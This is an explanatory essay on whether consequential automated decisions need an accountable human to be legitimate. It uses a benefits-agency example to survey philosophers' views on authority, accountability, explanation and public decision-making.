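# Human oversight as a condition for legitimate authority

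## What does it mean for a decision to be legitimate and for a person to answer for it?

Human oversight means that a person monitors, approves, reviews or sets the limits of an automated system. A common defence of it is that people catch errors. Some philosophers and lawyers make the stronger claim that a consequential decision binds people rightfully only if it can be traced to a person who can deliberate, justify it and be held to account. Others hold that the quality of decisions matters most, whoever or whatever makes them. This disagreement in political and moral philosophy would exist without computers, since large organisations have long produced decisions that nobody in particular seems to have made. Automation has made it harder to ignore, because software can now process a case from application to outcome without anyone looking at it.

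Suppose a benefits agency pays a family a monthly allowance as long as the family's income stays under a legal limit. In one arrangement, an officer reads the file, concludes that the family has earned too much and stops the payments. In another, software compares tax and benefit records each night, calculates that the family is over the limit and stops the payments without involving an officer. The family may receive the same letter either way.

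### Power, authority, legitimacy, justice and acceptance

The agency has power over the family in both arrangements. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Seth Lazar (2022) defines power as one-way control, the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. Power in this sense is neither good nor bad in itself, and a burglar with a knife has it too.

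Authority is the standing to give directives that others have reason to follow simply because someone with that standing gave them. If the agency asks for three months of payslips, the family has a reason to send them even if bank statements would be better evidence. The same request from a neighbour would not give them that reason.

Legitimacy is the right to make and enforce decisions that bind others. An agency with this right may stop the payments over the family's objections. It may have the right even when it is mistaken about the family's income, much as a court can convict the wrong person after a fair trial. Justice concerns whether people get what they are due. If a legislature set the income limit cruelly low, the agency could still have the right to apply that unjust rule, though most people think some rules are too vicious to bind.

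Acceptance is people's belief that power is used rightfully. Social scientists often also call this belief legitimacy, which causes much confusion. The family may accept an unlawful stop because it trusts the agency, or reject a faultless one because it does not. A survey showing that people prefer a human officer does not establish whether the officer has the better right to decide.

### What power is for, how people use it, and who they are

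Lazar argues that anyone with power over others faces three separate questions: what they use it for, how they use it, and whether they are the right people to use it. He calls the corresponding standards substantive justification, procedural legitimacy and proper authority. He uses them again in *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), where he argues that people can properly govern by means of algorithms so long as they meet all three. He uses "legitimacy" a little more narrowly than in everyday speech, only for how power is used, and "authority" for the right to use it. Legitimacy in the broad sense, the right to make and enforce binding decisions, depends on both how power is used and who uses it.

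The agency can answer the "what" question easily enough. It stops some payments to reserve a limited fund for the families who qualify.

On the "how" question, Lazar wants the powerful to stay within a defined sphere and use no more power than their purpose needs. Inside that sphere they must follow clear rules that people can know in advance, treat like cases alike, and let anyone who faces an adverse decision see the evidence and mount a defence. People must also have working ways to challenge the powerful and, in the end, to replace them. Suppose the family really was over the limit, but the officer stopped the payments because of an anonymous tip that she refused to show them. Her result is correct, but she has still failed on "how" because the family had no chance to reply.

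A correct decision can also be illegitimate because of who made it. This would happen if a contractor's employee, whose login should have been cancelled, opened the same file, applied the published rule perfectly, heard the family out and stopped the payments, although nobody had given him the job. Lazar thinks the right to exercise governing power rests on democratic authorisation, which must be public. His example is a town that appoints 100 litter constables by secret random selection and keeps no record. When a constable orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish, she cannot prove she was appointed, and Lazar concludes that the town's attempt to create authority has failed.

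Lazar argues that who made the decision and how they made it matter even if the family was not entitled to the money, because power threatens three values. It exposes people to the risk of wrongful interference, which threatens their liberty. It places some people above others, which threatens their equality. It also lets a few members steer the community, which threatens its collective self-government. A good enough end can override these objections, but only if no less objectionable means would achieve something comparable. Even then, the objections leave what he calls a moral residue, something still to regret. In his view, the family may have little to complain about if the decision was right, beyond any infringement of its right to a fair process, but the wider public does have a complaint because it is entitled to settle who exercises power and how. This will not persuade readers who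 doubt that the public loses anything when an unauthorised person makes the right decision, and much of the later argument depends on whether that doubt is justified.

The question of who decides matters more with software, because whoever sets the software's margin of tolerance affects every family in the country, while a harsh officer affects only the families on her own caseload. Lazar's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The chief executive of the company that makes it could shift bail decisions across dozens of jurisdictions by telling the engineers to prefer one definition of fairness to another. Lazar writes that before such software, an individual could have that much influence only through the proper legislative and judicial processes.

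How much weight the "how" and "who" questions deserve depends on what makes a decision procedure legitimate. Instrumentalism is the view that a procedure is legitimate only because, and only so far as, it yields good results. Proceduralism is the view that features of the procedure itself make it legitimate, whatever its results. People with mixed views count both and accept that they may have to trade one against the other. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, a paper on government by algorithm, John Danaher (2016) favours a mixed view and doubts whether anyone holds pure instrumentalism.

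### Causing a decision and answering for it

Suppose the agency was wrong and the family was under the limit. The family will ask who is responsible, and "responsible" can mean several things.

The weakest kind of responsibility is causal. The software caused the payments to stop in the same way that a storm causes a roof to come off. Most accounts of moral responsibility require more than a causal link, typically some control over what happened, knowledge of the relevant facts and an opportunity to act otherwise. The overview article *Responsibility Gaps* gives the example of a person whose house a storm has destroyed. That person may understandably look for someone to blame, but nobody is to blame if everyone took reasonable precautions. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when it seems that someone should be responsible for a wrong but nobody meets the conditions for moral responsibility.

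David Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues that everyday moral practice contains three distinct conceptions of moral responsibility. In a review of *Responsibility from the Margins*, the book in which Shoemaker developed the idea, Talbert (2016) explains how they differ. Attributability concerns character. An officer who enjoys cutting off families' payments is cruel, and contempt for her is fitting. Answerability concerns judgement, so one can sensibly ask her why she stopped a family's payments rather than continuing them. Accountability, in Shoemaker's sense, concerns regard for others, so anger at her makes sense as a demand that she grasp what she did to the family.

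He separates them because some people seem to be appropriate targets of one response but not another. A psychopath can be cruel, and so deserve disdain, while being unable to see other people's interests as reasons. Someone with a mild intellectual disability may be a poor target for criticism of her moral reasoning but still be quite able to feel what she has done to another person.

Angela Smith (2012), in a reply also called *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, thinks one conception of responsibility is enough. In her view, to be morally responsible for something is to be open in principle to demands to justify it. What Shoemaker calls attributability is therefore not a form of responsibility, and what he calls accountability is answerability in cases where someone has broken an obligation to others. She admits she sees no way to settle their disagreement over some of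 his examples. The field has not since agreed on which kinds of responsibility there are. Shoemaker (2020), in *Responsibility*, lists rival theories that recognise one of these kinds, two, all three, or a different set.

The benefits case does not require a choice between the two philosophers, because both recognise answerability, the state of being a proper target for a demand for reasons. In Smith's test, asking a man why he is so short can only be a request for an explanation, since his height reflects no judgement of his that he could defend. When the family asks the officer why their payments were stopped, she can defend her judgement or concede that it was mistaken. The software can at best give them an explanation, such as a mismatch between two records, and somebody else has to defend treating that mismatch as decisive.

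Smith says "in principle" because a person can be answerable in this sense even though there may be nobody in a position to make the demand. Accountability, in the sense that matters for public institutions, requires someone to answer to. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify his conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be an official or an organisation. The forum can be a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office, a professional tribunal or even a journalist.

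Scholars have disputed the last element, the possibility of consequences. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough, but Bovens holds that this possibility separates being held to account from providing information alone. The forum need not punish anyone or impose the consequences itself. In many countries an ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against public bodies, cannot impose penalties but still secures redress, because parliament can press the minister, who can press the agency. Bovens therefore prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions", and he counts bad publicity among them.

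The definition excludes several things that often pass for accountability. If the agency publishes the software's source code, it becomes more transparent, but no particular body has yet questioned it. If it consults claimants' groups before buying the software, it invites participation, whereas accountability concerns past conduct. Bovens also distinguishes accountability from control. A minister can control the agency by ordering it to switch the software off, without first hearing its justification.

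Legal liability is also distinct from blame. A court may order the agency to repay the family even if no officer did anything blameworthy, and an officer may owe the family nothing in law even if an ombudsman finds that the officer was careless. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Trystan Goetze recalls Helen Nissenbaum's proposal from the 1990s to make software developers strictly liable for their products, meaning liable even when they have done nothing wrong. Goetze considers such liability at best a partial solution. Under strict liability someone has to compensate the family, but the family may also want an explanation, an apology and a corrected system.

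### The accountable-person condition and its four versions

Goetze's article opens with a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation, which said that a computer "must never make a management decision" because it can never be held accountable. This is a blunt statement of the accountable-person condition, the claim that a consequential decision is legitimate only if it can be traced to a person who can deliberate, justify it and be held to account.

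To deliberate is to weigh the reasons for and against a decision in a particular case, including reasons that nobody foresaw when writing the rule. Goetze describes a student with no credit history who applies for a loan. A human adviser can learn that the applicant is a student and qualifies for a special offer, but a program with no field for student status cannot use that fact. The family might be in the same position if a single late payment of last year's wages pushed it over the limit. To justify is to give reasons that bear on whether the decision was right. This may be impossible when nobody understands how a system reached its result, a problem known as opacity, which Danaher regards as a threat to legitimacy. To be held to account is to answer to a forum of the kind that Bovens describes.

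A person can have one of these capacities without the others. An officer whose rulings nobody can appeal may deliberate carefully but answer to no one. A press officer can recite good reasons for a decision she had no part in. A minister who resigns over a scandal at the agency has faced consequences, even though he never saw the files.

The IBM slide's argument that a computer must not decide because it cannot be accountable also needs the premise that whoever makes a decision must be the one who answers for it. Goetze's own argument does not establish that premise. He points out that even the most accurate system will produce errors, that technically correct outputs can still do harm, and that someone needs to be accountable in these cases too. This is a good reason to have somebody answer for the software, but a weaker reason to have somebody make each decision in its place. There are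 therefore different versions of the accountable-person condition, depending on how closely that person must be involved in the decision.

To see how much staff time each would take, suppose the software flags 3,000 families a month and a careful look at one file takes half an hour.

The case-by-case version requires a person to make each decision. The software may sort files and recommend decisions, but no payment stops until an officer has made up her own mind. This takes 1,500 hours of work a month, or about ten full-time officers. This is the rule on the IBM slide, which allows no exceptions.

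The review version requires a person who can reconsider and reverse any decision on request. The software may stop payments by itself if a family who objects can reach someone with the power to restore the money. If one family in twenty objects, the agency needs 75 hours a month for reviews, half of one officer's time. The agency saves time by not reviewing the cases of families who do not object, but some of those families will have lost money they were due. It must therefore tell every family that the review exists and give each one enough information to use it. Lazar comes close to this version when he writes that people exercise power legitimately only if others can contest what they do. But he would let the public's representatives bring the challenge as well as the family, so his requirement does not always give each complainant access to a person who can review the decision.

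On the system version, somebody must answer for the rules or the system that produced the decision. The agency's director of payments, for instance, might approve the software, publish its error rate and appear before a parliamentary committee when it goes wrong, without ever having heard of the family. Lazar concentrates on this level. He argues that the powerful can meet their duty to explain themselves by showing that either their individual decisions or the decision system is legitimate. He says the appropriate choice probably depends on how much each decision matters to the individual and how feasible it is to explain decisions one by one. By that test, a family's income seems important enough to favour having the agency answer for individual decisions. The system version may also be unfair to the director. Bovens uses the term "hierarchical accountability" for arrangements in which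 the person at the top answers for everyone below, and he notes the moral objection to penalising people out of proportion to what they personally did.

In the institutional version, it is enough for the agency itself to answer, without any individual doing so. Bovens calls this corporate accountability and explains why it appeals to courts, which can hold an organisation to account for a collective outcome without working out which official did what. The available consequences vary by country. When he wrote, most European countries gave public bodies some immunity from criminal prosecution, and only Norway, Denmark and Ireland accepted the criminal liability of both central and local government. Bovens offers corporate accountability as a practical strategy for forums that face many contributors to one outcome, not as a condition of legitimacy. Anyone who uses it as such a condition has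 to explain how an organisation can deliberate, or why deliberation isn't required.

The stricter versions do not quite include all the weaker ones. An agency where an officer decides every case but nobody hears appeals satisfies the case-by-case version and fails the review version. Another agency could combine automatic stops with review on request and a director who answers for the software, and many people would think it better governed than the first.

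Writers also differ over how strict the condition is. Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, reports that people often treat the ability to locate moral responsibility as a necessary condition of permissible medicine, just war and other high-stakes activities. Lazar holds that accountability is necessary for legitimacy, but that a sufficiently good end could, in theory, make an illegitimate use of power permissible all things considered. His introduction states the requirement without that exception. On a mixed view such as Danaher's, human participation and understanding are among the virtues of a procedure, and one may have to weigh them against better results. Any of the four versions can take the strict form or the weaker one. An agency official who says "a person should review these cases" might mean that the agency has no right to act otherwise, or only that review has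 benefits to weigh against its drawbacks.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers have their own terms for a person's role in an automated process. Danaher takes them from the debate about military drones. With a human in the loop, a weapon selects targets and uses force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can override it. With humans out of the loop, it acts without human oversight or override.

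He then applies the terms to tax enforcement. An in-the-loop system picks people to audit only when an official asks it to. An on-the-loop system sorts data continuously and issues recommendations, arrest warrants or court summonses, and officials choose whether to carry them out. An out-of-the-loop system leaves everything to the machines. The example doesn't quite fit the weapons definitions, because officials who decide whether to carry out each summons seem to be in the loop. Real systems are often just as hard to classify. At the benefits agency, the clearest contrast is between an officer who must sign before a payment stops, an officer on night duty who sees the list and can cancel a stop before it takes effect, and a process that no officer watches.

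The case-by-case version needs a person in the loop. The review version does not need one when the payment stops, because the reviewer comes in afterwards. The system and institutional versions are compatible with any of the three arrangements. Being in the loop does not guarantee that a person can do what the accountable-person condition requires. Danaher observes that some systems rely on factors too complex for a human explanation, so even a person in the loop may be ill-equipped to second-guess them. An officer who signs all 3,000 stops a month is also in the loop, even if no court, ombudsman or superior can ask her to explain them.

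## Must someone be able to give the reasons for a decision?

When the family stops receiving payments, it will probably ask why before it asks who decided. Many political philosophers think that whether the decision binds the family depends partly on the answer to "why". On this view, the state owes people reasons they can understand and examine, because it imposes decisions on them whether or not they agree. A decision that nobody can explain would fall short even if it was correct. Philosophers who accept this need for reasons differ on whether a person must supply the explanation.

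### Danaher's argument from opacity

Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind public decisions, and so limit what people inside the system can do. He means the term neutrally, and it does not require machines to have seized power. His complaint about such systems is that they are opaque. This is separate from the familiar complaint that they gather people's data in secret, because they would still be opaque even if everyone had agreed to hand over their data.

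The argument is that legitimate procedures for making public decisions must allow people to take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithmic systems threatens legitimacy because it leaves less room for both.

Danaher models the argument on David Estlund's case against rule by the knowledgeable, in which a procedure must be justifiable to people in terms they can grasp. If a tax authority says only that its program picks out likely evaders, he thinks this is too little, because a state that coerces people on such terms fails to respect them as moral equals. People need not follow every step of the calculation, but they must be able to examine and criticise the factors the program uses. For the family, "our system detects excess income" would be too general. If the agency says it counts any mismatch between tax and benefit records as undeclared income, the family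 can dispute that rule.

Danaher supports the second premise with the example of Amazon's warehouses. A traditional warehouse groups similar goods together, but Amazon's software puts each item wherever there is shelf space and then plots a route for the worker who collects it. The workers know the purpose of this arrangement, but they could not find the items without the software. The example illustrates dependence better than illegitimacy, since few people think that workers have a right to understand where the items go. Danaher fears that public administration could similarly move from programs that officials can understand to programs that nobody can.

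He gives three reasons why such programs would be hard to keep intelligible. Companies and governments have an interest in secrecy. Many programs use machine learning to derive their own rules from past examples, and their programmers often cannot say exactly why they produce a given output. New programs also run on top of older ones written by other teams, so someone who understands one program may not understand the combined system.

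### Why he rejects both resistance and accommodation

The writer Evgeny Morozov has urged people to sabotage such systems. Danaher doubts that this is feasible, because the technology that feeds them is already everywhere and increasingly hard to notice. He also doubts that it is desirable, since software can help an understaffed tax authority find evasion that its officials would miss. Software might also be fairer. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that it protects minorities by leaving less room for officials' unconscious bias. Danaher does not fully endorse this, since programmers can build in their own biases, but he thinks careful design could reduce the problem. He therefore considers opacity a serious but not decisive objection.

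He then considers four ways to keep the software and restore people's understanding of it. The most obvious is human review. But if nobody can interpret the system, the reviewer can check little. If only specialists can interpret it, citizens and courts have to take the specialists' word, which brings back the rule by the knowledgeable that worried Estlund.

The other three proposals are stranger. One is to sharpen people's minds with drugs or implants, but modest improvements would only help ordinary people catch up with experts, who cannot follow these systems either. Another is for citizens to record officials as officials record them, but a recording of an official does not explain the software she uses. The third is to give everyone a software assistant to interpret the government's software, but somebody else would have to build the assistant, and its owner might simply defer to it.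 Danaher points to chess teams that pair a person with a computer, where a top player can be a handicap because he second-guesses the machine too often. Deferring to the computer can help such a team win, but it does not improve the player's understanding of the game.

His best hope is to combine a law that allows only systems humans can understand with enhancements that give more people the ability to understand them. He is not optimistic that the enhancements will arrive in time. Much of his pessimism comes from his high standard, which is that citizens should understand public decisions without depending on experts. He concedes that governments already fail to meet it. Readers who are content to rely on experts, such as a good lawyer in a tax appeal, will find human review far more promising than he does.

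### What citizens can understand, and who owes them an explanation

*Legitimacy and automated decisions* (Chomanski, 2022) separates two kinds of opacity that bear on this standard. Some programs are opaque only to people who cannot read code, a skill they could in principle learn. Others may be inscrutable even to computer scientists. If people only need to be able to understand a program in principle, a readable one meets the standard even if hardly any voter will ever read it. Requiring actual understanding would also rule out much ordinary policy, since few claimants could reconstruct how a ministry set its income limit. Anyone who keeps the first premise therefore has to say what an ordinary citizen can reasonably be expected to know. Chomanski argues that the threat Danaher describes has troubling implications for social justice, but he also finds good reasons for governments to use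 algorithms.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity can make government illegitimate, but only because it leads to breaches of rulers' duties and the public's rights. A minister who conceals her reasons, for example, may wrong people to whom she owes an explanation. An algorithm does not seem to have such duties in the relevant sense, so the standards that philosophers developed for human rulers apply to it with less force. Volkov concludes that anyone who thinks rule by algorithm is illegitimate needs a new argument, though he doesn't conclude that it is legitimate.

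His objection is strongest against an imagined state in which an algorithm oversees the government. It is much weaker against the benefits agency, because the agency has duties of its own and still has them after it buys a program that has none.

### Lazar's publicity requirement

Lazar argues from the position of the people who authorise power. He imagines a state that uses power for good ends but whose citizens have no way to find out whether it follows proper procedures or has the right to rule. He thinks such a state is illegitimate almost by definition. Citizens cannot enforce limits on power if they cannot tell when officials exceed them. Citizens also lack equal standing with those in power if they cannot tell whether they have it, because a social relation depends partly on how the people in it understand it.

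He adds that authorisation resembles consent. Suppose a woman going abroad agrees to let a friend use her car, and her neighbour sees the friend getting ready to drive it away. Unless the neighbour can learn of the agreement, he has reason to intervene. If the friend can show him the keys, he has some evidence that she agreed. The secretly chosen litter constables could show no similar evidence that they had been authorised. The public also needs some way to check whether a permission it once gave still stands.

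Under Lazar's publicity requirement, a reasonably competent citizen must be able to determine that those in power are using their power legitimately and have the right to use it. Those in power must therefore be able to explain their decisions, chiefly to the political community and only secondarily to the person affected. They need not explain every decision as they make it, as long as they could do so on request. Where disclosure would help people game the system, they can explain their decisions to the public's representatives instead.

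Lazar asks the agency to explain which rule it applied, what evidence it used, who made the relevant choices and whether a small change in the data would have reversed the result. It does not have to describe the inner workings of a neural network. One of his examples is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent thousands of people automated demands to repay benefits. Once a lawsuit had exposed how the scheme worked, people could see without advanced computer science that it averaged incomes over time, a rule it should not have applied.

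Proof that the family really was over the limit would not satisfy Lazar, because it would answer only his "what" question. People may also need an explanation most when a decision was wrong and so has no sound justification.

He also argues from self-government. Someone who follows an astrologer in everything and happens to prosper is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are good. He concludes that a community that relies on opaque systems is likewise less self-determining. The comparison supports this claim, which is only about degree, and a community might reasonably give up a little self-determination for much better hospitals.

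### Do human officials explain themselves any better?

People often do not know why they acted as they did. An officer may sincerely cite the income limit when she actually acted out of irritation at the family's tone. If hidden motives make a decision illegitimate, then human government has always been illegitimate. Lazar takes up this objection and cites John Zerilli and colleagues, who ask whether critics of opaque software apply a double standard.

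Lazar rejects this bleak view of human reasoning, but his main reply does not depend on knowing what officials were thinking. An institution can explain a decision by showing what procedure the officer followed, what evidence she used, what rationale she presented and whether similar families received similar treatment. Her private irritation matters less if others can test the decision from the file alone. This is a good reply, but it weakens the argument for requiring a human officer in every case. If the standard is a good record, software that keeps one can also meet it, as Lazar accepts.

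### Reasons that lead back to the legislature

Another argument specifies what kind of reason officials must give. It draws on the philosopher Thomas Christiano, who holds that people must be able to see that institutions treat them as equals, because they disagree about justice and tend to misjudge one another's interests. Some political theorists extend his view from legislatures to officials and courts. On this account, officials have power in order to carry out what a democratic legislature has decided. Their decisions are legitimate only if they serve the legislature's aims and rest on publicly accessible reasons that connect those aims to the facts of the case.

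The police may fine a motorist because they measured him driving above the speed limit, but not because he drives a sports car, even if sports-car owners speed more often. Similarly, software that compares the family's income with the legal limit uses the reason the law supplies, but software that stops payments because the family resembles past overclaimers does not, however often it is right. Publishing the list of resemblances would end the secrecy, but it would not make resemblance a legal reason to stop payments.

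Officials also rely on patterns, as when they profile travellers, and cannot explain some of their judgements. A police officer who recognises a suspect can say little more than that she recognises him. The theorists who make this argument concede that a camera doing the same job is no worse in this respect. They also accept that an unexplained automated decision may be legitimate if the choice to introduce the software was public and reasoned, and if the bodies that hear appeals do not automate their own decisions.

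The concession allows much useful software, but it is hard to reconcile with the sports-car example. A government might have excellent public reasons for adopting a program that fines people by resemblance, and the motorist would still have no reason that concerned his own driving. He would have to rely on the appeal, which brings this position close to the review version of the accountable-person condition. Yet the theorists keep software out of appeals because an appeal must be accessible and rest on reasons. A program with simple, published rules might meet both requirements, so this argument alone does not explain why the appeal needs a human judge.

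### A right to explanation

Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts from the affected person's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's interests and values to decision-makers and to adjust one's behaviour to their rules. This interest matters especially in hierarchical institutions that people do not join by choice, such as a benefits agency, where a family cannot take its claim to a rival.

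On her account, an interest supports a right when it is weighty and widespread, when it faces a standing threat, and when protecting it requires limiting what decision-makers may do, with a burden they can reasonably bear. She regards opacity as such a threat and argues for both causal and normative explanations of the rules. The agency might explain to the family how its rule led to the stop and why it considers the rule a good one. With the causal explanation, the family could correct a wrong figure or turn down overtime next month. With the normative one, it could argue that the rule defeats its own purpose when it counts late wages twice.

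Some decisions have criteria that nobody can state in advance. A committee choosing among artists for a grant may discover what it values only as it compares their work. An explanation helps a rejected artist only if it is true and someone can check it, but a committee that used only checkable criteria might choose less well. Critics of the right to explanation point out that this conflict affects human decision-makers as well as software. It limits Vredenburgh's argument, though only slightly in the family's case, which depends on a fixed sum of money.

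Other critics doubt that explanations are the right remedy. In *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) argues that the kind of explanation that would serve people's reasons for wanting one is difficult, perhaps impossible, to get from automated systems. She recommends judging such systems by their outcomes. In *No right to an explanation* (2025), Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue that in most cases no such right exists. According to a summary by MINT Research, they consider it often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

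The benefits agency could check a random sample of files every week and repay anyone it had wronged, without the families understanding its decisions. If this protected them just as well, Vredenburgh's case would be weaker. A defender can reply that auditors find the errors they know to look for, while families know things about their own lives that no auditor would think to check. The strength of the right depends on how often families catch errors that auditors miss, which is an empirical question.

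### Justifying the system instead of the single case

An explanation can also leave the person who receives it worse off. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* examines counterfactual explanations, which tell people what they would have to change to get a different result. She imagines a child-protection program that tells parents to move house or seek therapy if they want to keep their child. The advice may be correct, and it gives them a way to get what they want, but they have little choice except to follow it and cannot tell whether the demand is reasonable. Such explanations give the state more power over their private lives.

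Full technical disclosure makes citizens depend on experts, who often work for the companies that built the model, because citizens cannot interpret its parameters themselves. Pamuk therefore wants officials to give what she calls a system-level justification, a public defence of what they designed the system to achieve, which errors they preferred to risk and who gains or loses from it. She accepts that their reasons may be partisan and leaves it to political debate to settle whether they are good enough.

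Her clearest example is the British government's calculation of school-leaving grades after the pandemic forced it to cancel exams. The formula combined each school's past results with teachers' rankings of their pupils. Almost 40 percent of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools did worst. From a counterfactual explanation, such a student would have learned that she needed to rank higher in her school. The government's own account showed that it had designed the formula to limit grade inflation and keep results in line with earlier years. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator and the education ministry's most senior civil servant both resigned.

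Pamuk says the system-level explanations triggered the outrage. They probably helped people direct it, but students could also compare their grades with their teachers' predictions, and they might well have protested without any official account. People who lose out under a benefits program, by contrast, may never discover that they have anything in common.

Pamuk also uses the case against Lazar. The minister had authorised the formula, it followed rules and it broke no discrimination law, so she thinks it passed his tests but was still unfair. Lazar could answer that it failed to treat like cases alike, since two equally able students could receive different grades because of how earlier pupils at their schools had done. But there was no settled legal rule on how much a school's history should count. Pamuk is right that someone had to make that choice, and that the public could reasonably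 ask them to defend it.

### Does it take a person?

Having people deal with the public does not guarantee that anyone can give the reasons for a decision. *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Problem of Opacity*, an article from SCL, a British society for technology law, describes a bank customer who still deals with human staff. The staff do not know how the credit-scoring system identified him as a risk, so they cannot tell him.

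In the reverse case, a legislature sets the income limit and leaves everything else to a program, which determines the margin of tolerance, stops payments and answers objections. Each letter accurately states the rule, its purpose and the figures in plain language. Anyone may inspect the program, but no official approved the margin or can change it.

This program would remove most of Danaher's worries, although people would have little part in its decisions beyond sending in their payslips. It would also give the public reasons that lead back to the legislature's limit. It would give Vredenburgh the explanations she asks for, but the family would gain little from arguing that the rule was bad unless something in the system could understand the objection and respond. Lazar would object more firmly, because he wants explanations to show what particular people contributed to a decision and to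 trace their authority back to the public. Here nobody chose the margin, so there is no such person to identify. Pamuk would object too, because she requires justifications to come from the officials who run the system.

They disagree partly because "giving the reasons for a decision" can mean three things. The first is simply to supply an explanation, as a press officer does. Engineers do something similar when they train a simpler model to approximate an opaque one and then report which factors seem to have mattered. Pamuk warns that the approximation may not be good enough. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *Algorithmic Explainability*, call explainable AI "fool's gold" and would rather face the trade-offs openly.

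The second is to have acted for the reason given. The irritated officer gives a lawful reason but did not act for it. The transparent program does better in one respect, since the rule cited in its letter is the one that stopped the payments. Philosophers may disagree over whether software can act for a reason, but the family can at least trust that the letter describes what happened.

The third is to stand behind the reason, which means treating it as a good one, defending it against objections and giving it up if the objections succeed. The transparent program could print a defence of its margin, and even an apology, but if Smith is right about answerability, only something with judgements of its own can be asked to defend them. The director of payments can do this for a margin that she approved, but an officer who signs 3,000 stops a month without reading the files cannot do it for any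 stop until she reads the file.

If people are entitled only to an accurate explanation, the transparent program gives them one without an official. If they are entitled to have someone take responsibility for the reasons, a reviewer or director can do so after the software has acted. Neither entitlement gives the agency a reason to have an officer decide each case.

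## Can a machine decide in the name of the public?

Suppose the benefits agency's program explains in plain language why it stops someone's benefits, and makes fewer mistakes than the officers did. Dorfman and Harel (2024) would still object to using it for some kinds of decision. In *Reclaiming the Public*, they argue that these decisions bind people rightfully only if they are the public's own, and that a decision made by software cannot be. Their objection is about who decides, so better explanations and fewer mistakes would not answer it.

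### Acting for people and acting in their name

Dorfman and Harel think a public institution must act in people's name, which means deciding from the citizens' point of view, so that they can regard the decision as one they made themselves. This is more than parents often do when they act for their children, which is to work out what would be good for a child and do it whether or not the child sees things the same way.

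They set two conditions. Under "perspectivism", a decision must reflect citizens' perspectives or at least be consistent with them. Under "attributability", it must be possible to attribute the decision to the citizens and, in some sense, to hold them responsible for it. This means that a citizen ought to take some responsibility for what her government does and cannot remain indifferent to it, though she doesn't necessarily share the guilt.

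The argument rests on freedom. People may deal with one another as equals in shops and at work and still be unfree if someone else makes their laws, even good ones. Elections help only to the extent that they bring decisions closer to what citizens believe and value. Dorfman and Harel even doubt that one can attribute a decision to the whole public when only a slim majority supports it.

Dorfman and Harel also explain why they will not defend public institutions on the basis of performance. If officials deserve their role because they are more efficient or more loyal to the general interest, a company or a computer program might do better in the next study. Dorfman and Harel want a defence that no such study could overturn, and they admit that they rely on a deeply held intuition that public institutions can be valuable in themselves. Readers who do not share this intuition may think it good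 that a study could change the answer.

### From private prisons to software

The argument grew out of a dispute about private prisons. In 2009 Israel's Supreme Court struck down a law that allowed a private company to run a prison, partly because the company's motives would be economic. In *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?*, a long review of the debate, Volokh (2026) criticizes the court for assuming that public officials serve the public and contractors serve only profit, although either may do the opposite.

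Dorfman and Harel don't need that assumption, since their objection covers charities as well as companies. In an earlier article, *The Case Against Privatization*, they argued that a private jailer can conform to the state's orders without executing them. In their view, punishment is more than confinement because it expresses the community's condemnation of a crime. A review on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, gives the example of a man who punches an innocent person in the face. Nearly everyone agrees that he did wrong, but most would resist the idea that a private person could punish him for it.

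A prison guard is also one person among many, so something has to make her acts the state's. Obedience alone is not enough, because her orders leave a great deal to her judgement. Volokh describes Dorfman and Harel's answer, which is that an agent's acts are the state's when she fills those gaps by deferring to the community's perspective ("fidelity by deference"). If she relies on her own judgement instead ("fidelity by reason"), her acts remain her own, however competent they are.

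Dorfman and Harel require that an official belong to a community of practice, a group of officials who work out together what the public interest demands. Politicians must also be able to guide that group, intervene in its work and change its norms, though the official does not have to consult a minister whenever she is unsure.

If this is what deference involves, software would fall short because it has no opinions to set aside and takes no part in the discussions through which officials decide what the public interest demands. A program may produce the same sentence that a conscientious judge would have chosen, but on this view it would only have conformed to the public's wishes without deferring to them.

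In *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?*, a chapter of their book, Dorfman and Harel (2024) add that a public decision must be transparent, open to challenge and "particitable", which seems to mean open to public participation. They argue that AI systems often fail these conditions for structural reasons that we should not expect better technology to remove. That is hard to accept for simple programs, because the agency could publish its code and let families appeal, and the public could take part when the legislature debated whether to adopt the program. The argument from deference is harder to answer by redesigning the software.

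Dorfman and Harel say that some goods are inherently public, so a private provider cannot supply them. Their main examples are criminal punishment and war, and they offer no complete list. For other goods, *Against Privatization as Such* (Dorfman and Harel, 2015) makes the weaker claim that handing services to outsiders cuts citizens off from decisions and erodes their sense of shared responsibility. They consider this a real loss that can still be justified. Unless stopping a benefit resembles punishment, their theory gives the agency a reason to hesitate over its software but does not forbid it.

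### What officials learn from one another

Frost (2024), in *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making*, also starts from communities of practice but focuses more on what officials know. She argues that administrators draw on tacit, practical knowledge as well as written rules, criticise and correct one another, and deal constantly with the public's elected representatives. In her account, this helps them keep track of what a divided public considers its interests, and it gives them some democratic legitimacy even though they are unelected.

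An officer in the benefits agency might notice that the income limit keeps catching seasonal workers whose wages arrive late. She mentions it to a colleague who has seen the same thing, their manager raises it with the ministry, and the ministry changes the guidance. A program trained on past files could process the same families for years without anyone having those conversations. Frost therefore expects the problem to persist even if engineers eliminate bias and opacity. She says machine learning leaves decisions with an "impoverished publicness", which suggests that they become less public but remain public to some degree.

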